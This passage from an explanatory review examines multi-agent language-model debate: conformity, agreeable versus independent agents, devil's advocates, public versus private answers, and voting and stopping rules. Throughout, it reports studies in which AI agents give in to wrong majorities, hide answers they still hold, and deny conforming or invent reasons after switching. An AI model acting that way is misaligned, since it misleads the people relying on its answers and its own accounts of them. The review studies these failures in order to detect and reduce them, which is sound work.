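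The trade-off also appeared with the milder prompt that Hao and colleagues used, which asked for a concrete reason before any change of answer. Among the 1,040 agent-question pairs most likely to follow peers (a fifth of the total), their percentages correspond to about 15 fewer changes from right to wrong, 22 fewer from wrong to right and 57 fewer from one wrong answer to another. So most of the changes that the prompt prevented would not have affected accuracy.

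Accuracy in this fifth fell by 0.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0), so a small benefit is still possible. Using the prompt on a random fifth of the pairs also had no detectable effect on accuracy.

The method for choosing the pairs used nine features that don't require the answer key, such as the agent's confidence, the number of peers that shared its answer and the size of the largest rival group. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.80 at predicting which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but only 0.66 at predicting corruptions. An outnumbered agent is likely to switch, but being outnumbered doesn't show whether its original answer was right.

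The prompt did help the vulnerable agents that the researchers selected using the answer key, but 39 percent of them still switched to a wrong answer, compared with 53 percent without the prompt.

### Mixing agreeable and independent agents

If every agent resists changing its answer, none will adopt a better one. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked for a better mixture by giving each debater one of eight prompts, ranging from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker". The peacemaker prompt told an agent to please the others, even at the expense of accuracy. The troublemaker prompt told it to prioritize accuracy and honesty, "even if it means disagreeing with the other agent's opinions or perspectives".

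The troublemaker's prompt more or less allowed it to dissent but, despite its name, didn't require it to. The experiment therefore compares honest agents with sycophantic ones and doesn't test what happens when an agent must object.

The researchers tried all combinations of the eight prompts in five-round debates between two agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| CommonsenseQA (percent correct) | Two Qwen agents | Qwen and Llama |
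|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 85.50 | 85.50 |
| Debate, no added prompt | 83.62 | 81.00 |
| Debate, worst combination | 81.98 | 78.95 |
| Debate, best combination | 83.87 | 82.06 |

The two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, and the Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were troublemakers. Yao and colleagues still recommend mixing the two types, because mixtures did best in other settings, including a group of one Llama and two Qwen agents. The choice of prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points.

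The evidence against very agreeable agents is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture. The best combinations beat a debate without added prompts by only 0.3 and 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA. The researchers chose them from dozens of combinations by their scores on the same questions, so those gains could be due to luck. Even the best pairs scored lower than a single Qwen agent.

Agreeable agents also have an advantage in groups of two that they don't have in larger groups. If one agent is right and the other is wrong, the right answer can win a majority only if the wrong agent gives in. In a group of five, three agents who are right can outvote two who refuse to change their answers. The best amount of agreeableness may therefore depend on the group's size and voting rule.

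When a separate judge chose the final answer, changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference. Yao and colleagues conclude that designers can keep the judge's agreeableness moderate or fixed and concentrate on the debaters.

### Compulsory opposition

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), an early study of AI debate, Liang, He and colleagues had one debater propose an answer and another oppose it, while a moderator decided. They varied a shared instruction about how strongly to disagree, from demanding full consensus to demanding that "Both sides must disagree with each other on every point of the debate". The milder default instruction stated that the debaters didn't have to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer.

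Liang and colleagues tested these levels of instructed disagreement with GPT-3.5 on translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. Under the strictest instruction, the debaters opposed each other 99 percent of the time, but an intermediate level produced better translations. They suggest that constant disagreement makes debaters try to win instead of looking for the truth, but they didn't test this explanation, and the comparison covers one old model and one kind of task. The second debater also had an opposing role at every level, so the experiment compared strengths of opposition and didn't test whether appointing an opponent helps.

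Their test questions suited a debate in which one agent has to reject the first answer, because that answer was usually wrong. In one question, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the model has to give her average speed. The obvious answer is 2, but she spends three times as long going up, so the right answer is 1.5. On 200 questions with traps like this, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 percent alone, 29.5 percent with a majority vote and 37.0 percent with the debate. This kind of debate did badly in Du and colleagues' comparison on MMLU, where GPT-3.5's first answer was right more often than not.

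Requiring an agent to object also makes its objections less informative. Suppose a majority is right 70 percent of the time, and an honest agent objects in 20 percent of cases when the majority is right and in 60 percent when it is wrong. If that agent objects, the chance that the majority is right falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44 percent. If the agent must always object, the chance stays at 70 percent, and the other agents can learn only from the reasons it gives.

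If the opponent also has to vote against the majority, the group loses an honest vote. When five independent agents each have a 70 percent chance of correctly answering a question with two possible answers, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. If one of them instead always votes against the majority of the other four, the group is right 78 percent of the time, with ties settled at random. The opponent's arguments would have to raise the group's accuracy by more than five percentage points for the role to improve the result.

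### Genuine dissent and devil's advocates among people

Psychologists have compared genuine dissenters with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the group's view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low amount and learned that two others agreed. In some conditions, another group member argued for a high amount. The researchers scripted these arguments and presented the same ones either as that person's real opinion or as the work of a devil's advocate, so only the participants' belief about the dissenter differed.

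After the discussion, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported their original view, whereas genuine dissent encouraged others to think in new directions.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one condition, the group knew the advocate held the assigned view, in another it knew the advocate held a different view, and in the third it didn't know what the advocate thought. The genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the devil's advocates.

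In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth gives one possible reason, that nobody can really argue with someone who is only pretending.

A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews that found the technique improves group decisions. They add that the benefit could come from the structure it gives the discussion rather than from the dissent itself.

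Their own experiment tested genuine dissent in 135 three-person groups, each choosing one of four job candidates in a hidden profile. Earlier results had been mixed. In Stasser and Titus's 1985 study, 83 percent of groups chose correctly when everyone had all the information. With hidden profiles, 24 percent did so when the members' information favoured the same wrong option, and only 12 percent when it favoured two different wrong options. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, 0 percent of groups that agreed beforehand chose correctly, compared with 5 percent of those with one dissenter and 50 percent of those in which all three members disagreed. But that study had only three candidates, so when all three members disagreed, one of them had to favour the right one.

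Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had groups of three choose among four candidates, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong. This let the researchers separate the effect of dissent from the effect of having a member who already knew the answer. Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when all their members were wrong, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate. One dissenter helped about as much as three different opinions. Dissent helped mainly by making discussion more intense, and to a smaller extent by making it less biased towards shared facts and members' existing preferences.

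Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied how 201 employees and managers looked for information in groups of three, in an experiment that included genuine and contrived dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite this experiment in their 2006 paper as evidence that a genuinely dissenting minority makes the majority more receptive to information against its view.

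### What carries over to AI agents

The most direct lesson from the human studies is to start with agents that already disagree. A controlling program can collect each agent's answer separately, then choose agents with different answers for the discussion. Using different models makes disagreement more likely, although in Ferreira and colleagues' tests the same variety also improved a plain vote.

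The benefit of more intense discussion may not automatically carry over from people to AI agents, because people who disagree can keep talking, whereas most AI debates run for a fixed number of rounds. The program running the debate may have to prompt agents for the missing information. In Babu and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, calling on quiet agents and asking for new evidence raised accuracy more than asking dissenters to explain themselves did.

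So far, the advantage of sincere dissenters extends to AI agents only by analogy with people. In the compensation experiment, participants read the same arguments but knew whether the dissenter was sincere. An AI agent knows this only if the text it reads states or reveals it, and the program can hide a dissenter's assigned role from the other agents. A direct test would show agents identical objections and label some as genuine and others as assigned. Qian's experiment came close to testing hidden roles by giving private instructions to object, but its survey questions had no correct answers, so it couldn't show whether hidden dissenters help a group reach a correct answer.

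Nemeth's explanation suggests a problem that hiding the role won't solve. An agent that has to object can't concede when its peers answer the objection, so the group can't use its continued disagreement to judge whether the answer was good.

A more flexible role would require an agent to look for an error but not to find one. After all the agents have answered separately, the program could prompt one of them to examine the leading answer and either name the first step it thinks is wrong and explain why, or report that it found no error. That agent would still vote for the answer it considers right. Chun and Ahmed found that assigning a critic led agents to address each other's answers more often, but no experiment covered here compares a critic that may find nothing with one that must object. Such a comparison should include questions on which the majority starts out right, because compulsory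 opposition does the most harm there.

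## Checking an agreement and choosing the group's answer

When the agents stop revising, they often all give the same answer. They may agree because some corrected their errors or because some gave in to the others, so agreement alone is no reason to accept the answer. Before applying a rule for choosing the group's answer, a designer can compare the agents' public answers with their private ones and trace why each agent changed its answer.

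### Public and private answers

The simplest check is to ask each agent for its answer again in a separate query and look for differences, although interpreting a difference is harder than finding one.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, set up discussions among 20 agents about policies such as phasing out petrol-powered leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against the policy and four a private belief in favour. Before the discussion, YS asked each agent for its true opinion and added, "Be completely honest, nobody else can see your response." Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of the opponents then made neutral or favourable statements in public. The prompts had also told opponents that others seemed supportive and that they should fit in. Without those two parts of the prompt, the range was still 52 to 92 percent.

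These figures show that agents often don't voice an opinion the prompt gave them. The figures don't reveal an opinion the model formed by itself, because an agent that repeats its assigned belief in private is still following its prompt. Counting neutral statements as conformity also makes silence on the issue look like agreement.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 scenarios that each have a correct decision. In one, a bank must allow, block or further review a suspicious transfer of $5 million. Four agents first decided separately. They then read scripted comments hinting that the group preferred a particular wrong decision, without mentioning any votes, and decided again. In another condition, they also saw the other agents' first decisions. The table shows five of the nine models.

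| Correct decisions (percent) | Before the comments | After the comments | With peers' first decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 56.1 |

Across the nine models, 10 to 47 percent of scenarios went from at least three correct agents to at most one. Neutral comments did much less damage, leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 72.8 percent. When asked what the group had privately decided, the agents gave an answer that differed from their peers' actual majority 56 to 77 percent of the time.

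"Private" here means before the comments. Nobody queried the agents privately afterwards, so the drop could be withholding, internalization or both. The last column shows that seeing the first decisions restored most models to their original accuracy but didn't take them meaningfully beyond it, so a program that had stored those decisions could have used them without running another round.

### Looking for dissent inside the model

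Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internal activity instead of asking for a private answer. Their questions require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify Spain and then its capital, Madrid. The agent first answered alone, and then three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. If the agent switched to Rome while still representing Spain internally, it had kept a premise of its original answer.

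Ni and Zou looked for the premise with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is poised to produce. Their score is how often the premise ranked among the top 100 word fragments, minus the same rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means both ranked there equally often. They also repeated the test with the agent's earlier answer hidden from it.

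| Model | Agents that gave in, earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden | Premise score, earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores come only from agents that gave in. These agents clearly still represented the old premise in three of the four models, and in all four when the earlier answer was hidden. The model can therefore work out the premise afresh from the question while it states the majority's answer. That is different from secretly believing the old answer, which Ni and Zou don't claim the agents did.

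A low score doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded either. When agents merely obeyed a coordinator's order to state a given answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to nearly zero for the other models. Strengthening the premise inside the model brought back the original answer in up to 41 percent of tests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated entity. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama.

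Ni and Zou also let agents debate freely and took a vote on the answers they read from the models' activity. In all four models, this vote was slightly less accurate after one revision than a vote on the stated answers. The method might help flag a doubtful agreement, but so far it is not a better way to choose the group's answer.

### What a private query can't establish

Asking an agent privately changes its prompt. The new prompt may promise secrecy, ask for honesty or signal that the first answer was suspect, and any of these can change the reply. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that five of six models conformed more when the set-up included an evaluation than when it didn't. An agent's answer can thus depend on the audience the prompt describes, so neither its public nor its private answer is necessarily its real view.

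Asking agents why they changed their answers is no more dependable. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) questioned agents that had just conformed. Llama 3 70B admitted conforming and changed its answer again in 129 of 254 cases. Qwen2-72B did both in one case, and in 222 cases it denied conforming and kept its answer. The difference may come from how the two models talk about themselves rather than from how they were influenced.

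To interpret the gap between private and public answers, the program can put the same private query to a control group of agents whose peers agreed with them. Suppose that the two answers differ in 12 percent of cases when an agent faces a contrary majority and in 9 percent when it doesn't. Then about nine points of the gap come from asking twice, and only about three from the majority. Trying two wordings of the query shows how much the wording affects the answers. Even with these controls, private dissent is a reason to re-examine the group's answer, not to reverse it, since the dissenter may be wrong.

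### Tracing each change of answer

Each time an agent changes its answer, the program should record the agent, the round, the old and new answers, and the messages the agent had just read. Without an answer key, the program can't label the change as a correction or a corruption, but it can record whether the agent moved towards the majority or away from it.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused it to change its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. The researchers then looked at the cases in which the agent changed its answer when allowed to finish.

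| Changes already present before any written reasoning (percent) | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

Agents therefore made about half or more of their changes in debate before writing their reasons. The written arguments may still be sound, but they often justify choices already made.

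Rerunning the agent without a message is a better test of influence. Batra and colleagues compared full peer messages with versions that contained only the answer or only the reasoning. With Qwen, the reasoning alone shifted the agent's preference towards the peer's answer more than twice as far as the answer alone did. They removed parts of the messages from all disagreeing peers at once, but a program can test one peer at a time. The program must keep the labels that show who wrote each message, because identical text had much more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier reply. Moving the text to another position hardly mattered.

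Their debates also show why it is worth tracing how a group became unanimous. When groups of three started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73 to 83 percent settled on the initial majority's answer. After three rounds of revision, debate improved on the first vote by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone.

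### Two unanimous results

In this invented example, five agents answer the question, "A hall is booked from 3 March to 20 March, including both dates. How many days is that?" Subtracting 3 from 20 gives 17, but that leaves out one of the end dates, so the right answer is 18. In both groups, A and B start with 18, while C, D and E start with 17. The last column shows the results when the program reran the change ten times without the messages named beside it.

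The first group ends on 17:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Private answer | Messages before the change, and stated reason | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17 | 17 | 18 | C, D and E: "most agents have 17" | 18 in 9 of 10 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17 | A, C, D and E: "I accept the consensus" | 18 in 8 of 10 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | No change | – |
| D | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | No change | – |
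| E | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | No change | – |

The second group ends on 18:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Private answer | Messages before the change, and stated reason | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | No change | – |
| B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | No change | – |
| C | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 | A: 3, 4 and 5 March are three days, but 5 − 3 = 2 | 17 in 9 of 10 |
| D | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | C: a list of all the dates, with a count | 17 in 8 of 10 |
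| E | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 | A: the same message | 17 in 9 of 10 |

In both groups, agents changed their answers because of their peers, so influence alone is not the problem. In the first group, A and B switched because they were outnumbered, and A still answers 18 in private. The five-to-nothing result is therefore no better supported than the original three-to-two vote. If C, D and E are copies of one model, even their three votes may amount to little more than one opinion.

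In the second group, three agents left the majority for a minority answer, and each cited something a reader can verify. Their switch deserves more confidence, though they may have chosen first and found reasons afterward. The program can settle the matter by listing and counting the dates. Without such a check, the audit can only suggest how much independent support an answer has.

### Consensus and voting rules

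No counting method would correct the first group's answer, because 17 leads in every round. But when the answers remain divided, the rule for combining them can decide the outcome. *Voting or Consensus?* compared seven rules in groups of three agents with different expert roles, all running Llama 3.

Under the three consensus rules, agents took turns improving a solution until more than 50 percent, more than 66 percent or all of them agreed. With three agents, two meet both lower thresholds, so majority and supermajority consensus are practically the same rule here.

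Under the four voting rules, agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on each other's final solutions. Each agent chose one solution in a simple vote, put the solutions in order in a ranked vote, and distributed up to 25 points among them in a cumulative vote. In an approval vote, it could support as many as it liked.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* is a master's thesis from December 2024 that appeared online in 2026. It reports the same experiments rather than replicating them, and adds a judge (one agent that writes the final solution) and a set of hard mathematics problems. Each cell below shows the score for the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 70-billion-parameter model second.

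| Score (percent) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 53.1 / 75.5 | 32.2 / 60.8 | 29.9 / 45.9 | 53.8 / 68.0 | 55.5 / 78.2 | 29.5 / 66.8 | 8.7 / 26.7 |
| Majority consensus | 53.2 / 74.0 | 36.4 / 57.3 | 32.3 / 43.7 | 43.1 / 58.2 | 59.9 / 80.1 | 27.8 / 61.3 | 9.2 / 23.2 |
| Supermajority consensus | 54.6 / 71.9 | 35.2 / 57.0 | 30.7 / 46.6 | 44.4 / 54.3 | 56.4 / 80.3 | 29.3 / 60.2 | 9.2 / 25.7 |
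| Unanimous consensus | 54.2 / 72.2 | 36.3 / 57.3 | 30.0 / 45.3 | 43.4 / 56.7 | 58.8 / 78.1 | 28.2 / 61.3 | 10.8 / 20.7 |
| Simple vote | 53.3 / 75.5 | 32.0 / 56.5 | 30.5 / 45.7 | 56.2 / 69.5 | 58.5 / 81.2 | 55.2 / 59.3 | 9.5 / 12.0 |
| Ranked vote | 49.2 / 73.3 | 33.1 / 54.3 | 27.3 / 44.2 | 58.0 / 70.6 | 56.2 / 80.3 | 52.5 / 59.5 | 6.8 / 12.0 |
| Cumulative vote | 52.6 / 72.5 | 28.3 / 53.0 | 31.3 / 43.9 | 55.8 / 69.7 | 61.2 / 80.0 | 56.8 / 60.0 | 9.0 / 11.9 |
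| Approval vote | 43.0 / 50.2 | 29.2 / 36.3 | 31.3 / 33.0 | 46.5 / 24.3 | 58.7 / 46.4 | 50.9 / 49.1 | 7.8 / 7.9 |
| Judge | 53.7 / 72.2 | 33.5 / 58.0 | 27.6 / 42.9 | 57.2 / 65.7 | 53.7 / 82.9 | 59.3 / 64.2 | 9.2 / 19.2 |

*Voting or Consensus?* recommends consensus for three knowledge tests and voting for three reasoning tests: SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension; StrategyQA, whose questions have unstated intermediate steps; and MuSR, which consists of murder mysteries. With the smaller model, voting led by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tests, and consensus led by 2.8 points on the knowledge tests.

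The recommendation to vote on reasoning tasks doesn't hold for the larger model. About two thirds of voting's total lead came from MuSR, where the smaller model had trouble following the prompt under the consensus rules. With the larger model, consensus did slightly better than voting on MuSR and about twice as well on the hard mathematics problems. Voting kept a clear lead only on SQuAD 2.0, though consensus was better there at recognizing questions that the text doesn't answer. On MMLU-Pro, MuSR and hard mathematics, one larger model reasoning alone scored higher than the group did under any rule.

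The rules also changed how long agents talked, with consensus taking 1.4 rounds on average and voting 3.4, so the scores reflect discussion length as well as the rule. The evidence against approval voting is clearer, because agents approved so many solutions on MMLU that 59 percent of discussions were still undecided after four rounds. A rule that forces a choice works better for agents that tend to agree.

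### Rules that can side with a minority

A majority vote over the last round does not account for how the agents reached their answers. Cui and colleagues replaced it with a score for each answer. An agent's first answer gets 20 points. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds another 20 points to it, while an agent that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and adds 30 to the new one. The program divides the points by the number of the round, so late changes count for less.

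Suppose that four agents first answer 40 and one answers 38, and that two of the four then switch to 38. The last round has a majority of three to two for 38, but the scores favour 40:

- 40 gets 80 points in round one, loses 25 because two agents leave, and gains 20 because two stay. The total is 75.
- 38 gets 20 points in round one, then 30 from the two agents that join and 10 from the one that stays. The total is 60.

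Here the score favors the final minority's answer because it still counts the agents' first answers, most of which matched it. The score doesn't help the group that settled on 17 days, where 17 ends with about 142 points and 18 with about 29. The rule treats a switch as a sign that an agent has found a better answer, so when A and B give in, the answer they switch to gains points.

The score's gains over a majority vote are net figures, so they don't show how many majorities it overturned rightly or wrongly. Some of the gain may also come from ties. Most of the groups had four agents and could split two to two, which a majority vote has to resolve arbitrarily but the score usually doesn't.

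In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), agents running GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions separately, then debated them for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the agent in the minority was right on 175 of those, or about one in four.

He and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict when the minority was right. It uses 22 features of the debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, such as a rating of each side's reasoning. The statistical model overturns a majority only when the predicted probability that the minority is right exceeds a threshold.

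| Method | Majorities overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Simpler statistical model, same features | 24 | 12 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |

The judge read the whole debate and found more of the correct minorities, but it overturned too many correct majorities, which He and colleagues attribute to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. Minority Sentinel also intervened less often, in 48 cases compared with the judge's 164, which may explain some of the difference. The 511 wrong overturns in the last row also seem to include questions on which both sides were wrong, where switching would not have lost a correct answer.

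Minority Sentinel's accuracy in overturning majorities varied by task. On GSM8K, all 11 of its reversals were right. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, 16 were right and 7 were wrong, and on CommonsenseQA, 3 were right and 2 were wrong. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same questions on which they report the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.1 points. The method requires past debates with known answers, and without them a designer has little basis for overturning a majority automatically.

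### When to stop

Waiting for everyone to agree is a poor stopping rule, because agents that keep talking nearly always end up agreeing. Batra and colleagues continued some debates for twelve rounds, after which 94 to 99 percent of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent when agents reconsidered alone. The three debating agents then counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and the agents working alone as 1.70 to 2.10, under the formula for correlated votes that Liu and colleagues also used.

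Early agreement can be uninformative. In *Voting or Consensus?*, 80 percent of MMLU discussions under majority consensus ended in the first round, often because agents only polished the first speaker's solution. Requiring every agent to start by drafting its own solution raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. Longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy on the same test.

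Letting agents challenge the group's final answer didn't clearly help either. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents to accept or replace that answer, the replacements made 3 percent of the challenged answers on the reasoning tests worse. Agents did challenge 75 percent of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted. They challenged the group's answer less often when they could read the discussion, so an agent checking for errors should perhaps see the answer before the discussion.

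These results favour a short discussion with a limit set in advance:

1. If the separate first answers all match, the program skips the discussion and spends any remaining effort on an outside check.
2. If they differ, discussion continues only while a round produces a new fact or an objection to a specific step.
3. It ends after two or three revisions in any case.
4. If the agents still disagree, the program applies the voting rule without pressing them to agree.

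Nobody has tested this combination. Its second condition also requires a program or model that can recognize a new objection, which is harder than counting matching answers.

### Reporting the minority's answer

A group that stops without agreement can still give one answer, but the person who receives it should know about the disagreement. In He and colleagues' debates, when the agents split two to one, the single agent was right about a quarter of the time. Someone who sees only the winning answer can't tell a split result from a unanimous one. Sheshanarayana and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the agents' first judgments and showing their disagreements.

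For the first group in the booking example, a minority report could read:

> The group's answer is 17 days. The final vote was 5–0, but two agents first answered 18, and one of them still does in private. Neither named an error when it changed its answer. The reason given for 18 is that both the first and the last date count, and no agent has answered this point.

A reader can now count the dates and find the mistake, even though every agent publicly endorsed it. The report has to be written from the stored record, because by the last round no agent still defends 18.

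Minority reports can also mislead. The minority was wrong in most of the two-to-one splits, and GPT-4o did more harm than good when it read whole debates and picked a side. A well-written wrong argument may persuade people just as easily. A report should therefore give the vote counts next to the reasons, and lead with reasons the reader can check. When a wrong answer would be harmful and nobody can check the reasons quickly, a split is grounds for postponing the decision or passing it to a person with better evidence.
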